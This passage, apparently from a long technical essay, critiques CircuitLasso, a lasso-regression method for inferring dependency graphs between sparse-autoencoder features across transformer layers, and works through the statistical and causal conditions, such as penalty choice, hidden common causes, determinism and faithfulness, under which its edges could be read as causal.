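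In the chain, joint regression gives no edge from x₁ to x₃, while regression on every pair of locations gives one with weight 0.4. Adding up the paths in the pairwise graph would then count the same influence twice, once as the edge of 0.4 and once through x₂ as 0.8 × 0.5, for a total effect of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

Restricting the graph to adjacent layers avoids the double counting but introduces a different error. Suppose the chain also has a shortcut of 0.3 from x₁ to x₃. The adjacent-layer graph cannot represent this shortcut, so the regression of x₃ on x₂ attributes part of its effect to x₂ and gives a coefficient of 0.65 instead of 0.5. Any information missing from the recorded features of layer 8 can distort the edges from layer 8 to layer 9 in the same way.

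This is acceptable because a joint regression would be very large. Over all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, it would have 66 blocks of 1.07 billion coefficients each, about 71 billion in total, and each feature in the last layer would have 360,448 candidate predictors but only 8,551 sentences to fit them on. Joint regression also works poorly when one location exactly determines another. Joint regression is the better choice for a few dozen components, or for SAE features after a strict preselection.

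Another option is to train the features themselves to suit regressions between adjacent layers. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) starts at the model's output and works backwards, training each layer's features to predict the next layer's features. This should make adjacent layers easier to connect than if their dictionaries were trained independently, but strong connections are then partly due to the training objective.

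### Why the best prediction can give the wrong graph

The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data, measuring the prediction error on the rest, and keeping the λ with the smallest error. This works well for prediction, but it tends to leave too many edges in a graph.

A small example with orthonormal predictors shows why. One predictor has a true coefficient of 0.8, which least squares estimates correctly. Ten others have true coefficients of zero, but their estimates are each 0.05 by chance. A threshold of 0.05 (λ = 0.1) removes all ten false edges but also shrinks the real coefficient by 0.05. The threshold that predicts best is slightly lower, about 0.045, because it shrinks the real coefficient less. It leaves each false coefficient at about 0.005, which hardly affects prediction but adds ten false edges to a graph with only one real edge.

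Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved in 2006 that this can happen even with unlimited data. In their example, only two variables are related, yet the probability that the best-predicting λ selects the wrong neighbours approaches 1 as the numbers of variables and observations grow. In *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023), Lyu, Tai and colleagues extended the result to general sparse graphs, including directed ones with a known order. They used a strict standard, counting a single wrong neighbour as failure. Their theorem also assumes normally distributed data, which SAE features are not, but their simulations showed the same problem with non-normal data and with methods other than the lasso.

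In those simulations, the extended Bayesian information criterion (BIC) did well. Ordinary BIC keeps an extra predictor only if it improves the fit by more than an amount that depends on the number of observations. In the extended version, that amount also grows with the number of candidate predictors. With 8,551 sentences, ordinary BIC keeps a predictor if its correlation with the unexplained part of the outcome is above about 0.033. If all 32,768 candidates were unrelated to the outcome, independent and normally distributed, about 86 would exceed that threshold by chance. A common setting of the extended criterion raises the threshold to about 0.048, which reduces the expected number of false predictors to about 0.3 per outcome. Both counts of false predictors could be higher with real SAE features.

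Shojaie and Michailidis give a formula that sets λ directly from a tolerated error probability. Adapted to 1.07 billion candidate edges and a 10% error probability, the formula gives a λ that removes correlations below about 0.07. This choice of λ controls only the probability of connecting parts of the graph that share no ancestor, and gives no guarantee for individual edges. In a language model, nearly all features depend on the same input tokens, so the guarantee covers few of the mistakes that matter.

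### When more data does not remove a false edge

Even the best λ can fail if an irrelevant predictor is too strongly correlated with the relevant ones. Suppose an outcome depends on two uncorrelated features, u and v, each with a coefficient of 0.5. A third feature, w, does not affect the outcome but has a correlation of 0.6 with both u and v. All three features have variance 1.

One unit of w can replace 0.6 units of u and 0.6 units of v. This adds 1 to the sum of coefficients and removes 1.2, so the penalty falls. The prediction gets slightly worse, but for a small enough amount of w, the penalty falls by more than the error rises. With λ = 0.2, unlimited data and the squared error averaged over observations, the lasso gives coefficients of 0.36 for u, 0.36 for v and 0.07 for w. Lowering λ shrinks the false coefficient on w, but it stays above zero as long as λ is positive.

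The irrepresentable condition rules out such cases. Suppose we regress each irrelevant predictor on the relevant ones, multiply each coefficient by the sign of that relevant predictor's true effect on the outcome, and add up the results. The condition requires the absolute value of each total to be below 1. Here the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. If v had a negative effect, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and w would satisfy the condition. Shojaie and Michailidis show that the lasso recovers the right graph under this condition and some others, such as a limit on the number of parents per node. We can't check the condition directly on real data because that requires knowing which predictors are relevant. With 32,768 overlapping features per layer, it is unlikely to hold for every outcome.

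Yin and colleagues argue that a real dependency will generally produce a nonzero coefficient. Even if that is true, a nonzero coefficient need not come from a real dependency, as w shows.

The adaptive lasso is one solution. It runs an ordinary lasso first and then a second one in which each coefficient has its own penalty, larger for those that came out small the first time. Shojaie and Michailidis multiply each penalty by 1 divided by the size of the first estimate, or by 1 if 1 is larger. In the example, the multiplier is 2.8 for u and v and 14 for w. Replacing u and v with w now adds 14 to the penalty for every 3.4 it removes, so w drops out. The second run needs a smaller λ because u and v have a higher penalty than before. With λ = 0.02, their coefficients are both 0.47.

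Shojaie and Michailidis prove that the adaptive lasso recovers the right graph without the irrepresentable condition, although the graph has to be sparser. In their simulations with 100 observations and 50 to 200 nodes, it made fewer errors than the ordinary lasso. If the first run sets a predictor's coefficient to zero, the second run can't restore it, so they advise a milder penalty for the first run. CircuitLasso uses the ordinary lasso, and adding an adaptive second pass would check its edges with little extra computation.

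### Correlated predictors and stability selection

Sometimes two predictors are too similar for their effects to be distinguished from the data. If they are identical and their weights should sum to 0.4, the lasso objective is the same for weights of 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or any other nonnegative split. If they are nearly identical, which one receives most of the weight depends on chance differences in the sample. SAE dictionaries often have several features for closely related concepts, so a missing edge may only mean that a similar feature received the weight instead. Adding a penalty on the squared coefficients (the elastic net) spreads the weight over similar predictors but makes the graph denser.

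Repeating the fit on different parts of the data can show which edges depend on such accidents. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, draw many random halves of the data, run the lasso on each half, and keep the predictors that it selects in a large fraction of runs. They tested this by predicting a bacterium's vitamin production from 4,088 of its genes, measured in 115 samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that any shuffled gene the method selected was a known mistake. A lasso with cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly. When they also varied the penalty on each gene at random from run to run, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

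They also derived an upper limit on the expected number of false selections. If the lasso selects q of p candidates on average, and a predictor has to appear in a fraction π of the runs, the limit is

q² / ((2π − 1)·p).

*Variable selection with error control* (2011) showed that the same limit holds with only two runs, one on each half of the data. If a predictor must be selected in both halves, the expected number of false selections is at most q²/p. If an irrelevant predictor has a probability of q/p of being selected in one half, its probability of being selected in both is (q/p)², and there are at most p such predictors. With ten predictors selected per outcome in each half, the limit is about 100 false edges across a pair of layers, out of a possible 327,680. Two half-size fits take about as much computation as one full fit, so there is little reason to omit this check.

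The limit assumes that all irrelevant predictors are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful for features that differ so much in how often they are active. Stability selection can also remove real edges. If two near-identical features are equally likely to be selected, the two halves of the data will select different ones about half the time, and neither feature will be kept. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a related group is selected, which would solve this. The edges that pass are those that reappear in new data of the same kind, and these include false edges caused by an unrecorded common influence.

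### The penalty in CircuitLasso

Yin and colleagues report how λ affects the regression that uses the last layer's features to predict whether a CoLA sentence is acceptable. This regression uses a classification loss instead of squared error.

| λ, as printed | Sum of absolute coefficients | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given | 99.36% | 71.10% | 0.9977 |
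| 0.00001 | 9,257.6 | 95.70% | 72.77% | 0.6684 |
| 0.00005 | 1,898.7 | 85.44% | 72.48% | 0.5566 |
| 0.0005 | 45.3 | 72.14% | 70.28% | 0.5566 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 70.44% | 69.14% | 0.6283 |

The labels of the last two rows are probably swapped. A larger penalty can't produce a larger sum of coefficients at the minimum, so 45.3 should belong to 0.0001 and 0.5 to 0.0005.

They chose λ = 0.00001 because it had the highest test accuracy. It beat 0.00005 by 0.29 percentage points, which is at most about six sentences, since CoLA has only 2,106 sentences outside the training set. The test loss is lower at 0.00005, where the coefficients add up to about a fifth as much. All the accuracies are also low, given that about 70% of CoLA sentences are acceptable. Accepting every sentence would score about as well as the last row. Most importantly, they chose the penalty by how well the regression predicts,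 which is unreliable for finding edges. The regressions between layers have different outcomes and a different loss, so this table can't be used to choose their penalty.

The coefficients at the chosen λ are less sparse than one might expect. Yin and colleagues report that 82.2% are below 0.01 in absolute value, 83.3% below 0.10 and 86% below 0.41. The remaining 14%, nearly 4,600 features, amount to more than one for every two training sentences. The top five features, led by the "-self" feature, have coefficients between 10.5 and 12.3. Yin and colleagues write that these five "clearly dominate the distribution", but together they make up only 0.6% of the sum of absolute coefficients. A drawing of the top few features therefore shows a small part of what the regression uses.

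### The 2023 experiment on Pythia-70M

This all assumes that a linear equation can describe how one feature depends on others. The 2023 experiment on Pythia-70M tested this assumption for features before and after the model's MLPs, using individual tokens without averaging over prompts.

The researchers first left out the sparsity penalty and compared a linear map with a small MLP trained to make the same predictions. The MLP had a lower error on average, but most of its advantage came from a few features. They counted a feature as nearly linear if the linear map's error, normalised by layer, exceeded the MLP's by less than 0.001:

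| Layer | Nearly linear features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.1% |

Many of the exceptions had very high activations on the first tokens of a text or on the first full stop or line break. The percentages are probably too high, because the cut-off of 0.001, which the researchers called somewhat arbitrary, is the same for every feature. A feature that is rarely or weakly active has a small error under any model, so it can pass even if the linear map predicts it poorly.

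For the sparse fit, they tried six penalties from 0.0000001 to 100 and plotted prediction error against the sum of absolute weights. The curve bent at 0.001. They chose 0.0008, slightly below the bend, to reduce the error, and refitted only the nearly linear features. Choosing the penalty by eye in this way doesn't control false edges. They trained with gradient descent. Without soft-thresholding, this usually leaves small weights near zero instead of exactly at zero, so someone has to decide which weights count as edges.

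Some of the resulting equations are easy to read. The output feature that combines "former", "old" and "young" works like a weighted OR, since any of the three words activates it. Another output feature responds to words like "said" when no quotation comes before them. Its equation is a weighted AND NOT, with a positive weight on a feature for "said" and a large negative weight on a feature for "said" shortly after a quotation. When the researchers deleted the quotation mark from a text, the activation of the negatively weighted feature fell. This confirms what that feature responds to, but doesn't show that the MLP subtracts it.

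They repeated the comparison for attention and found that a linear map from a token's own features also seemed to predict many of the features after attention. Attention can bring in information from earlier tokens, which this map never receives. They found this strange, and they had not normalised the errors. One possible explanation is that a token's own features correlate with what attention brings in from earlier tokens, in which case the map would predict the output well without describing how the model computes it.

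## What must hold before an edge can be read as a cause

When two variables predict equally well, we can't determine from prediction accuracy which one the network uses. A regression coefficient can be read as a direct effect only if the system that produced the data meets several conditions. The easiest way to find these conditions is to start from a system that meets them all.

### The favourable case

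Suppose each node follows the equation

x_j = Σ A[i, j]·x_i + ε_j, summing over the earlier nodes i,

where the noise terms have mean zero and positive variance and are independent of each other. A[i, j] is then the direct effect of x_i on x_j. With unlimited data and no penalty, regression finds the coefficients b_i that minimise the average squared error of predicting x_j by Σ b_i·x_i. Substituting the equation for x_j splits this error into three terms:

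E[(Σ (A[i, j] − b_i)·x_i)²] + 2·Σ (A[i, j] − b_i)·E[x_i·ε_j] + Var(ε_j).

The middle term is zero because each earlier node depends only on its own noise and the noise of nodes before it, all of which are independent of ε_j. The last term doesn't depend on the coefficients. The first term is never negative, and it is zero when every b_i equals A[i, j], so the regression returns the direct effects.

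The substitution requires linear equations. The middle term vanishes only if the nodes are in the right order, since a later node among the predictors would contain ε_j. For the term to vanish, causal sufficiency must also hold, meaning that no unrecorded variable influences two or more recorded ones. An unrecorded common cause would be part of both x_i and ε_j and make them correlated.

Noise in every node makes the regression coefficients unique. If some weighted sum of the predictors had zero variance, adding it to the prediction would change the coefficients but not the error. The determinant of the predictors' covariance matrix equals the product of their noise variances, so such a sum exists exactly when at least one noise variance is zero.

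The derivation doesn't use the no-cancellation assumption, usually called faithfulness, which most causal-discovery methods need. It says that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal path, not a coincidence. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) gives a classic example of a violation. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancel, pills and thrombosis are independent.

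A regression on all earlier nodes still recovers both effects. In the three-node chain, a shortcut of −0.4 from x₁ to x₃ cancels the path through x₂. Regressing x₃ on x₁ alone gives 0, but regressing it on x₁ and x₂ gives the correct −0.4 and 0.5. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) describes a different cancellation, in which x₁ drives x₂ but the two are independent given x₃. For example, weights of 0.4 from x₁ to x₂, 0.8 from x₁ to x₃ and 0.5 from x₂ to x₃ produce this cancellation. Regressing each variable on all the others would miss the edge from x₁ to x₂, but regressing each on all earlier nodes finds it, because x₃ is never used to predict x₂. Cancellation becomes a problem again when the regression leaves out some earlier nodes, as CircuitLasso does for SAE features.

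### Which conditions a trained network meets

| Condition | What it does in the derivation | Status in a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Known order | Keeps later nodes out of the predictors | Holds between locations |
| Causal sufficiency | Keeps a node's noise unrelated to its predictors | Fails for SAE features and for partial recordings |
| Linear equations | Allow one number per edge | Fail, though some steps are close to linear |
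| Independent noise in every node | Makes the coefficients unique and keeps predictors and noise unrelated | Fails completely |
| No cancellation | Matters only if earlier nodes are missing | Unknown |

Only the order of the nodes is known from the architecture, and even that takes some care to get right. In the standard architecture that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formalises, all attention heads in a layer read the same states, computed before that layer, so one head can't feed another in its own layer. Some models, including the Pythia family, also run the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel. For these models, placing attention before the MLP would allow edges from attention to the MLP in the same layer, which cannot exist.

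Causal sufficiency is hard to satisfy because the prompt influences every activation. The recorded predictors would have to carry all of the prompt's influence on the outcome, except for influences that reach only the outcome. Yin and colleagues say the condition holds "only approximately", because the residual stream carries contributions they don't model and the SAEs leave a reconstruction error. They don't measure how close the approximation is.

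The linearity assumption fails because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the prompt, normalisation divides by the size of the activation vector, and MLPs and SAE encoders apply nonlinear functions. A coefficient is therefore the slope of the best linear approximation over the recorded prompts.

Training adjusts a network's weights together, so cancellation need not be the exact coincidence it is usually assumed to be. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues note in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) that their version of the no-cancellation assumption holds almost surely if all coefficients are random, independent draws from continuous distributions. Cancellation may also sometimes be useful. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear information from the residual stream by reading it and writing its negative.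 If such a component worked perfectly, its contribution would exactly cancel the one already in the stream.

### The noiseless chain

A network has no noise. The prompt fixes every activation, so all the variation in the data comes from the choice of prompts.

The three-node chain without noise is

x₂ = 0.8·x₁
x₃ = 0.5·x₂,

where x₁ varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a regression predicts x₃ by a·x₁ + b·x₂. Since x₂ is 0.8·x₁, this prediction equals (a + 0.8b)·x₁, while x₃ is 0.4·x₁. Every pair with a + 0.8b = 0.4 therefore fits perfectly:

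| a (from x₁) | b (from x₂) | Sum of absolute coefficients | Predicted x₃ if x₁ = 1 and an intervention sets x₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

The first row describes the network. The third has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, so the lasso returns it, with the coefficients shrunk slightly. The resulting graph has an edge from x₁ to x₃ that isn't in the network and lacks the real edge from x₂ to x₃. Collecting more prompts or testing on held-out ones can't reveal the mistake, because all four rows predict perfectly. Setting x₂ to zero does reveal it, because x₃ falls to 0 in the network while the lasso's surrogate still predicts 0.4.

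The lasso selects x₁ only because x₁ has the larger scale and so needs a smaller coefficient. If the weights were 1.25 and 0.32 instead of 0.8 and 0.5, the total effect would still be 0.4, but x₂ would have the larger scale. The lasso would then return a = 0 and b = 0.32, which is correct, but for a reason unrelated to the network's wiring.

Standardising the variables removes this preference, but the graph then depends on the software used to fit the lasso. The columns for x₁ and x₂ become identical, so the lasso objective is the same whichever one gets the weight. FISTA, starting from zero, splits the weight evenly, as in the second row of the table. Coordinate descent, another common lasso algorithm, updates one coefficient at a time and gives all the weight to whichever column it updates first.

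*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that such ties have probability zero if the entries of the predictor matrix come from a continuous distribution. SAE features don't meet this condition because most of their values are exactly zero. Two features that are active only on the same single sentence have identical columns after scaling. Even a unique solution can be wrong, as in the unstandardised chain.

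Adding noise to x₂ helps, but how much is enough depends on the scaling. If x₁ has variance 1 and the variables are unstandardised, the lasso keeps the false edge from x₁ at every penalty that leaves any edges, unless noise makes up at least 20% of the variance of x₂. With standardised predictors, any amount of noise is enough if the data are unlimited, but may not be if they are limited. For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in x₂ and 0.5 in x₃. With 8,551 observations, the standard error of an ordinary least-squares estimate of b is about 0.54, larger than the true coefficient of 0.5.

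### What causal discovery can recover without noise

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, point out that a chain x₁ → x₂ → x₃ always violates the no-cancellation assumption when x₂ is an exact function of x₁. Given x₁, x₂ is constant, so it is independent of x₃ even though it causes x₃. The PC algorithm, a standard method, deletes an edge whenever it finds two variables independent given others. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, explain that it removes both possible edges to x₃, because x₁ and x₂ each make the other redundant. The lasso keeps one of these edges, but possibly the wrong one.

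Li and colleagues propose searching for the graph with the fewest edges whose implied independences all hold in the data. In the limit of unlimited data, this finds the true graph, or one that implies the same independences, if there are no unrecorded common causes and all the sparsest graphs imply the same independences. The noiseless chain fails the second condition because any of the three nodes could be the middle one, and all three versions have two edges. Knowing the order rules out x₃ as the middle node but doesn't settle whether x₁ or x₂ drives x₃. Li and colleagues also warn that the BIC score, which contains the logarithm of the noise variance, breaks down as that variance approaches zero. This matters for anyone who uses BIC to choose the lasso penalty.

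For linear systems, Yang and colleagues require only that each effect contain at least one independent source of variation that its direct cause lacks. This is weaker than requiring every node to have its own noise, and it allows x₃ to be an exact function of x₁ and x₂ together. The noiseless chain fails even this condition because all three nodes share a single source. Applying the method to a language model would require separating the prompts' independent sources of variation, and it is unclear that text has such sources, since topic, grammar and sentence length tend to vary together.

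*Inferring Deterministic Causal Relations* shows that the distributions of two variables can reveal which one causes the other, even when an invertible function links them without noise. Yang and colleagues note that this analysis doesn't hold for linear functions. In a network, the architecture already gives the direction, and the difficulty in the chain is deciding which of two earlier nodes is the parent.

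*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, 2024) argues that when some variables are exact functions of others, there is usually no causal graph whose missing edges match the independences in the data. It proposes a different kind of model to replace graphs. In a transformer, fixing the complete state of layer 7 makes layers 8 and 9 constant, so every feature in layer 8 becomes independent of every feature in layer 9.

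*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 forum post, concludes that no faithful graph exists over a network's activations. It also describes a toy experiment that swapped activations between runs to compare candidate circuits. Four scores singled out one set of nodes, but versions of that circuit with different edges all scored the same. Each swap replaced either the whole candidate circuit or everything outside it, so the scores unsurprisingly couldn't distinguish between different edges.

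A coarse causal graph may be recoverable even when a more detailed one is not. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives an example in which one coordinate of a vector is an exact function of another and both affect an outcome. Applying the PC algorithm to the separate coordinates gives no edge from the vector to the outcome, but treating the vector as one node gives the correct edge. Similarly, a regression might show that one attention head feeds into another even if it can't show which coordinates carry the connection.

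Determinism is less of a problem when the graph is already known. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, show that knowing some variables are exact functions of their parents can let us compute effects that we could not otherwise determine from the data. It can also reduce how many variables need to be recorded. A neural network's wiring supplies such a graph, though a very dense one.

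### How far varied prompts and nonlinearity help

In the noiseless chain only one quantity varies, whereas prompts differ in many ways. A feature in layer 9 usually depends on parts of the prompt that a given feature in layer 8 doesn't reflect, so the two are rarely exact multiples of each other. This variation can make the coefficients unique, as noise does. Noise also keeps the unexplained part of the outcome unrelated to the predictors, which variation across prompts doesn't guarantee.

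To see the difference, let u be another property of the prompt, independent of x₁, and suppose

x₂ = 0.8·x₁ + 0.6·u
x₃ = 0.5·x₂ + 0.3·u.

If nobody records u, the regression can reconstruct it from x₁ and x₂ and fit perfectly, with coefficients of −0.4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. This solution is unique, but it includes a false edge from x₁ and doubles the coefficient of the real edge from x₂. If x₃ didn't depend on u directly, the same regression would give the correct coefficients, 0 and 0.5.

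Nonlinearity can also make the regression more or less likely to find the true causes. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and x₃ = 0.5·x₂. If x₁ takes both positive and negative values, x₂ is not a multiple of x₁, and the only perfect linear fit is the correct one. Now suppose x₁ is never negative, x₂ is its square, and x₃ is the square root of x₂. Then x₃ always equals x₁, and the regression gives a weight of 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. This fit is also perfect and unique, but it leaves out x₂, through which all of x₁'s influence on x₃ passes.

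The number of prompts is a separate limitation. The CoLA regressions have more candidate predictors than sentences, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the training sentences equally well, even if every feature had its own noise. The penalty then determines which set the regression reports. It favors small coefficients, which may not belong to the components the network uses.

### States and component outputs

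Which effects count as direct also depends on the choice of nodes. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that in a common type of transformer, the residual-stream states of all tokens at any one layer determine the output, however the model arrived at those states. They checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters by transferring states between runs on different tasks. At every layer, the patched and original output distributions were identical, as expected from the architecture.

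The complete layer 8 state satisfies causal sufficiency for the step to layer 9, so a direct edge from layer 2 to layer 9 would be an error. If such an edge appears in a graph of SAE features, the dictionary or the averaging has probably lost information between those layers.

Regressing on one layer at a time also makes sense when the recorded states are complete. Layer 7 then determines layer 8, so including both as predictors recreates the ambiguity of the noiseless chain. Regressing on layer 8 alone avoids this ambiguity if the recording of layer 8 is complete.

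A long-range edge between component outputs can be a direct effect, because the residual stream carries each output past the layers in between. The stream starts from the original token vectors (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). Every component can read these vectors, so they should be among the predictors. Leaving them out omits a common cause of all the other nodes.

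Mixing states and component outputs as nodes can make the predictors redundant. The state after a layer is exactly the state before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP parts. If a regression uses all four vectors to predict a later component, any one of them can be replaced by a combination of the other three. A dataset with both kinds of node therefore needs separate regressions, none of which includes all four vectors as predictors.

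### What CircuitLasso claims

Yin and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that they don't rely on theorems that guarantee recovery of a causal graph. They call the unexplained part of each activation a "linearization error" instead of noise, and they don't assume it is independent of the predictors. Since they use the weights only to rank dependencies, it would be unfair to criticise the method for not estimating exact causal effects.

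The more modest claim, that the method recovers a "dependency skeleton", is a problem because Yin and colleagues describe the skeleton in two ways. They say that it shows which components influence which others, and also that it summarises the "linear-projection structure" of the recorded components. A regression can provide the second, which is about prediction. The first is causal and doesn't follow from the second, as the noiseless chain shows, because there the lasso gets the skeleton itself wrong, not just the weights. Their appendix also returns to the claim that the matrix "encodes the causal relations between neuron locations".

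They argue that the map is conservative because the residual absorbs whatever the model leaves out and the penalty removes weak dependencies from any source. But the residual can absorb only the part of an omitted influence that the predictors can't reproduce. The rest goes into the coefficients, as u did above. The penalty also doesn't distinguish a real edge from a false one of the same strength, so a strong unrecorded common cause can produce an edge that survives it.

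Their main argument for the skeleton is that a true dependency in the network "generically" gives a nonzero regression coefficient, meaning that exceptions require an exact coincidence. Marx and colleagues cite a proof of this kind for linear systems with normally distributed noise and for discrete systems, both without unrecorded common causes. But the lasso drops the real edge in the noiseless chain whenever the weight from x₁ to x₂ is nonzero and between −1 and 1, so its exceptions don't require an exact coincidence.

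Linear regression also misses some nonlinear dependencies. Marx and colleagues give the example of XOR, where an outcome depends on whether exactly one of two causes is present. A model that judges grammar might have a similar feature, active when either the subject or the verb is plural but not both. Suppose that subjects and verbs vary independently and that all three features are either 0 or 1. The coefficient for a plural subject is then 1 − 2q, where q is the share of plural verbs. It is 0.4 if 30% of verbs are plural, 0 if half are, and −0.4 if 70% are. An exact zero requires a coincidence, but the sign and strength of the edge depend on the prompts even though the network is the same.

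In practice, coefficients also have to be large enough that the penalty doesn't set them to zero. Marx and colleagues cite earlier work that found near-violations of the no-cancellation assumption surprisingly often in finite samples. If each real edge independently had a 5% chance of being too weak to detect, the chance of recovering all edges of a 100-edge circuit would be about 0.6%.

Yin and colleagues also report that a nonlinear version of CircuitLasso finds essentially the same skeleton. This is useful evidence that the linear form doesn't distort the graph much. It provides little evidence about the other conditions, because both versions use the same recordings, with the same components missing and no noise.

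### Two audits of causal language

Interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence and claims by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung is association, the next is the effect of an intervention, and the highest is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung can't by itself support a claim on a higher one.

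This scheme was applied to 186 claims from 50 papers, of which 185 could be scored. Of those, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method supported. Most of these were one rung too high, but 12.4% of all scored claims were two rungs too high. An example is a paper that used a probe to find that activations predict a concept, then wrote that the model "encodes" it. In the 16 papers on circuit discovery, the average rate of overclaiming was 64%.

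These numbers depend on how one reads phrases such as "the circuit", which the scheme treats as a claim that no other circuit exists, although many authors may only mean the one they found. Reclassifying 12 claims that rested solely on such conventional wording lowered the overall rate to 47%. Language models did the annotation, and they agreed moderately with each other. Joshi and colleagues stress that the audit measures how readers could interpret the wording and is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

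By their codebook, a correlation in recorded activations belongs on the lowest rung of the causal ladder, while the verb "influences" signals a claim about interventions, which is one rung higher. A lasso graph therefore can't support the claim that some components influence others until someone tests its edges with interventions.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether ten papers stated the assumptions their causal claims need. None had a section devoted to these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. In eight, a validation score, such as how much of a model's behaviour a circuit preserves, fully or partly replaced an argument that the proposed mechanism was the cause.

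A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no such section. This adds little evidence, because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which would rarely show whether the main text has such a section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score as causal support, depending on how the audit resolved disagreements between the two coders. Lin and Liu chose both samples deliberately instead of at random, and they don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field.

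They want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions and explain what changes if they fail. For each core assumption, it should also offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or possible counterevidence. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

CircuitLasso does better on this standard than most of the papers in the audits. It discusses its assumptions at length and identifies which ones fail, and its nonlinear version tests one of them. Similar tests are possible for the others. To test causal sufficiency, one can remove a recorded component that is known to matter, refit the graph, and count how many new edges appear among the components it feeds. To test for the ambiguity of the noiseless chain, one can predict each parent in the graph from the other candidate predictors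 on held-out prompts. If almost none of the parent's variance is left unexplained, one can't tell from the data whether the edge belongs to that parent or to the components that predict it.

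## How networks produce false edges and hide real ones

When the conditions for reading a learned graph causally don't hold, the graph can contain false edges and miss real ones. These errors arise through different mechanisms, and detecting them takes different checks. The numerical examples below assume unlimited data, independent zero-mean noise and, unless λ is specified, no penalty.

### Unrecorded common causes

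Suppose a property t of the prompt, with variance 1, activates a feature f₁ in one layer and a feature f₂ in the next:

f₁ = t + ε₁
f₂ = t + ε₂,

where each noise term has variance 0.25. If nobody records t, regressing f₂ on f₁ gives a slope of Cov(f₁, f₂)/Var(f₁) = 1/1.25 = 0.8. Yet setting f₁ to any value leaves f₂ unchanged. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, illustrate this with toy data on two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. Knocking out the gene that causes the trait reduces it, but knocking out the one that only shares a cause with it changes nothing.

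Including t among the predictors removes the false edge, but including a noisy measurement of t removes only part of it. The coefficient on f₁ is still 0.44 when the measurement error has variance 0.25, and 0.04 when the variance is 0.01.

Yin and colleagues report a likely false edge in their GPT-2 graph, from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. They call it spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. In "He said that himself was hungry.", "hungry" comes two tokens after "himself", so a feature active on "hungry" cannot influence one active on "himself".

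They are less sceptical about an edge from a hunger feature in layer 9 to an "ate/eat" feature in layer 10, which they present as causal because hunger leads to eating. But the fact that hunger leads people to eat is little evidence that one feature drives the other inside GPT-2. They describe another edge in the graph, from an eating feature in layer 8 to the same hunger feature, as anti-causal. Sentences about food could produce both edges even if none of the features influenced another.

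Researchers may hide a common cause from the regression if they first drop the SAE features that are active on a large share of tokens. Many people suspect these features of being training artefacts, but Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that some of them track a token's position and others its context.

One sign of a hidden common cause is a slope that changes with the choice of prompts. In the example, the slope falls to 0.5 on prompts where t has variance 0.25 and rises to 0.94 where it has variance 4. A real linear edge would have the same slope in both sets, but the slope of a real nonlinear edge might also change, so a changing slope is not conclusive and needs further checks.

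Covariances among four features can also help. If f₃ and f₄ depend on t in the same way as f₁ and f₂, then

Cov(f₁, f₃)·Cov(f₂, f₄) − Cov(f₁, f₄)·Cov(f₂, f₃) = 0,

because all four covariances equal 1. Adding a direct edge of 0.5 from f₁ to f₃ changes the result to 1.625 − 1.5 = 0.125. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*, generalise this idea to the rank of larger covariance matrices, which limits how many variables are needed to account for the dependence between two groups. Their method can locate hidden variables in linear systems if each has enough recorded effects and neighbours. A result of zero doesn't prove that the common cause is hidden, since a single recorded node could also carry all the dependence. In a language model, any four features probably share several causes, so the four-feature version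 will often be too small.

### Signals that the residual stream only carries

Suppose f₈ and f₉ measure the same direction in the residual stream after layers 8 and 9. Then

f₉ = f₈ + w,

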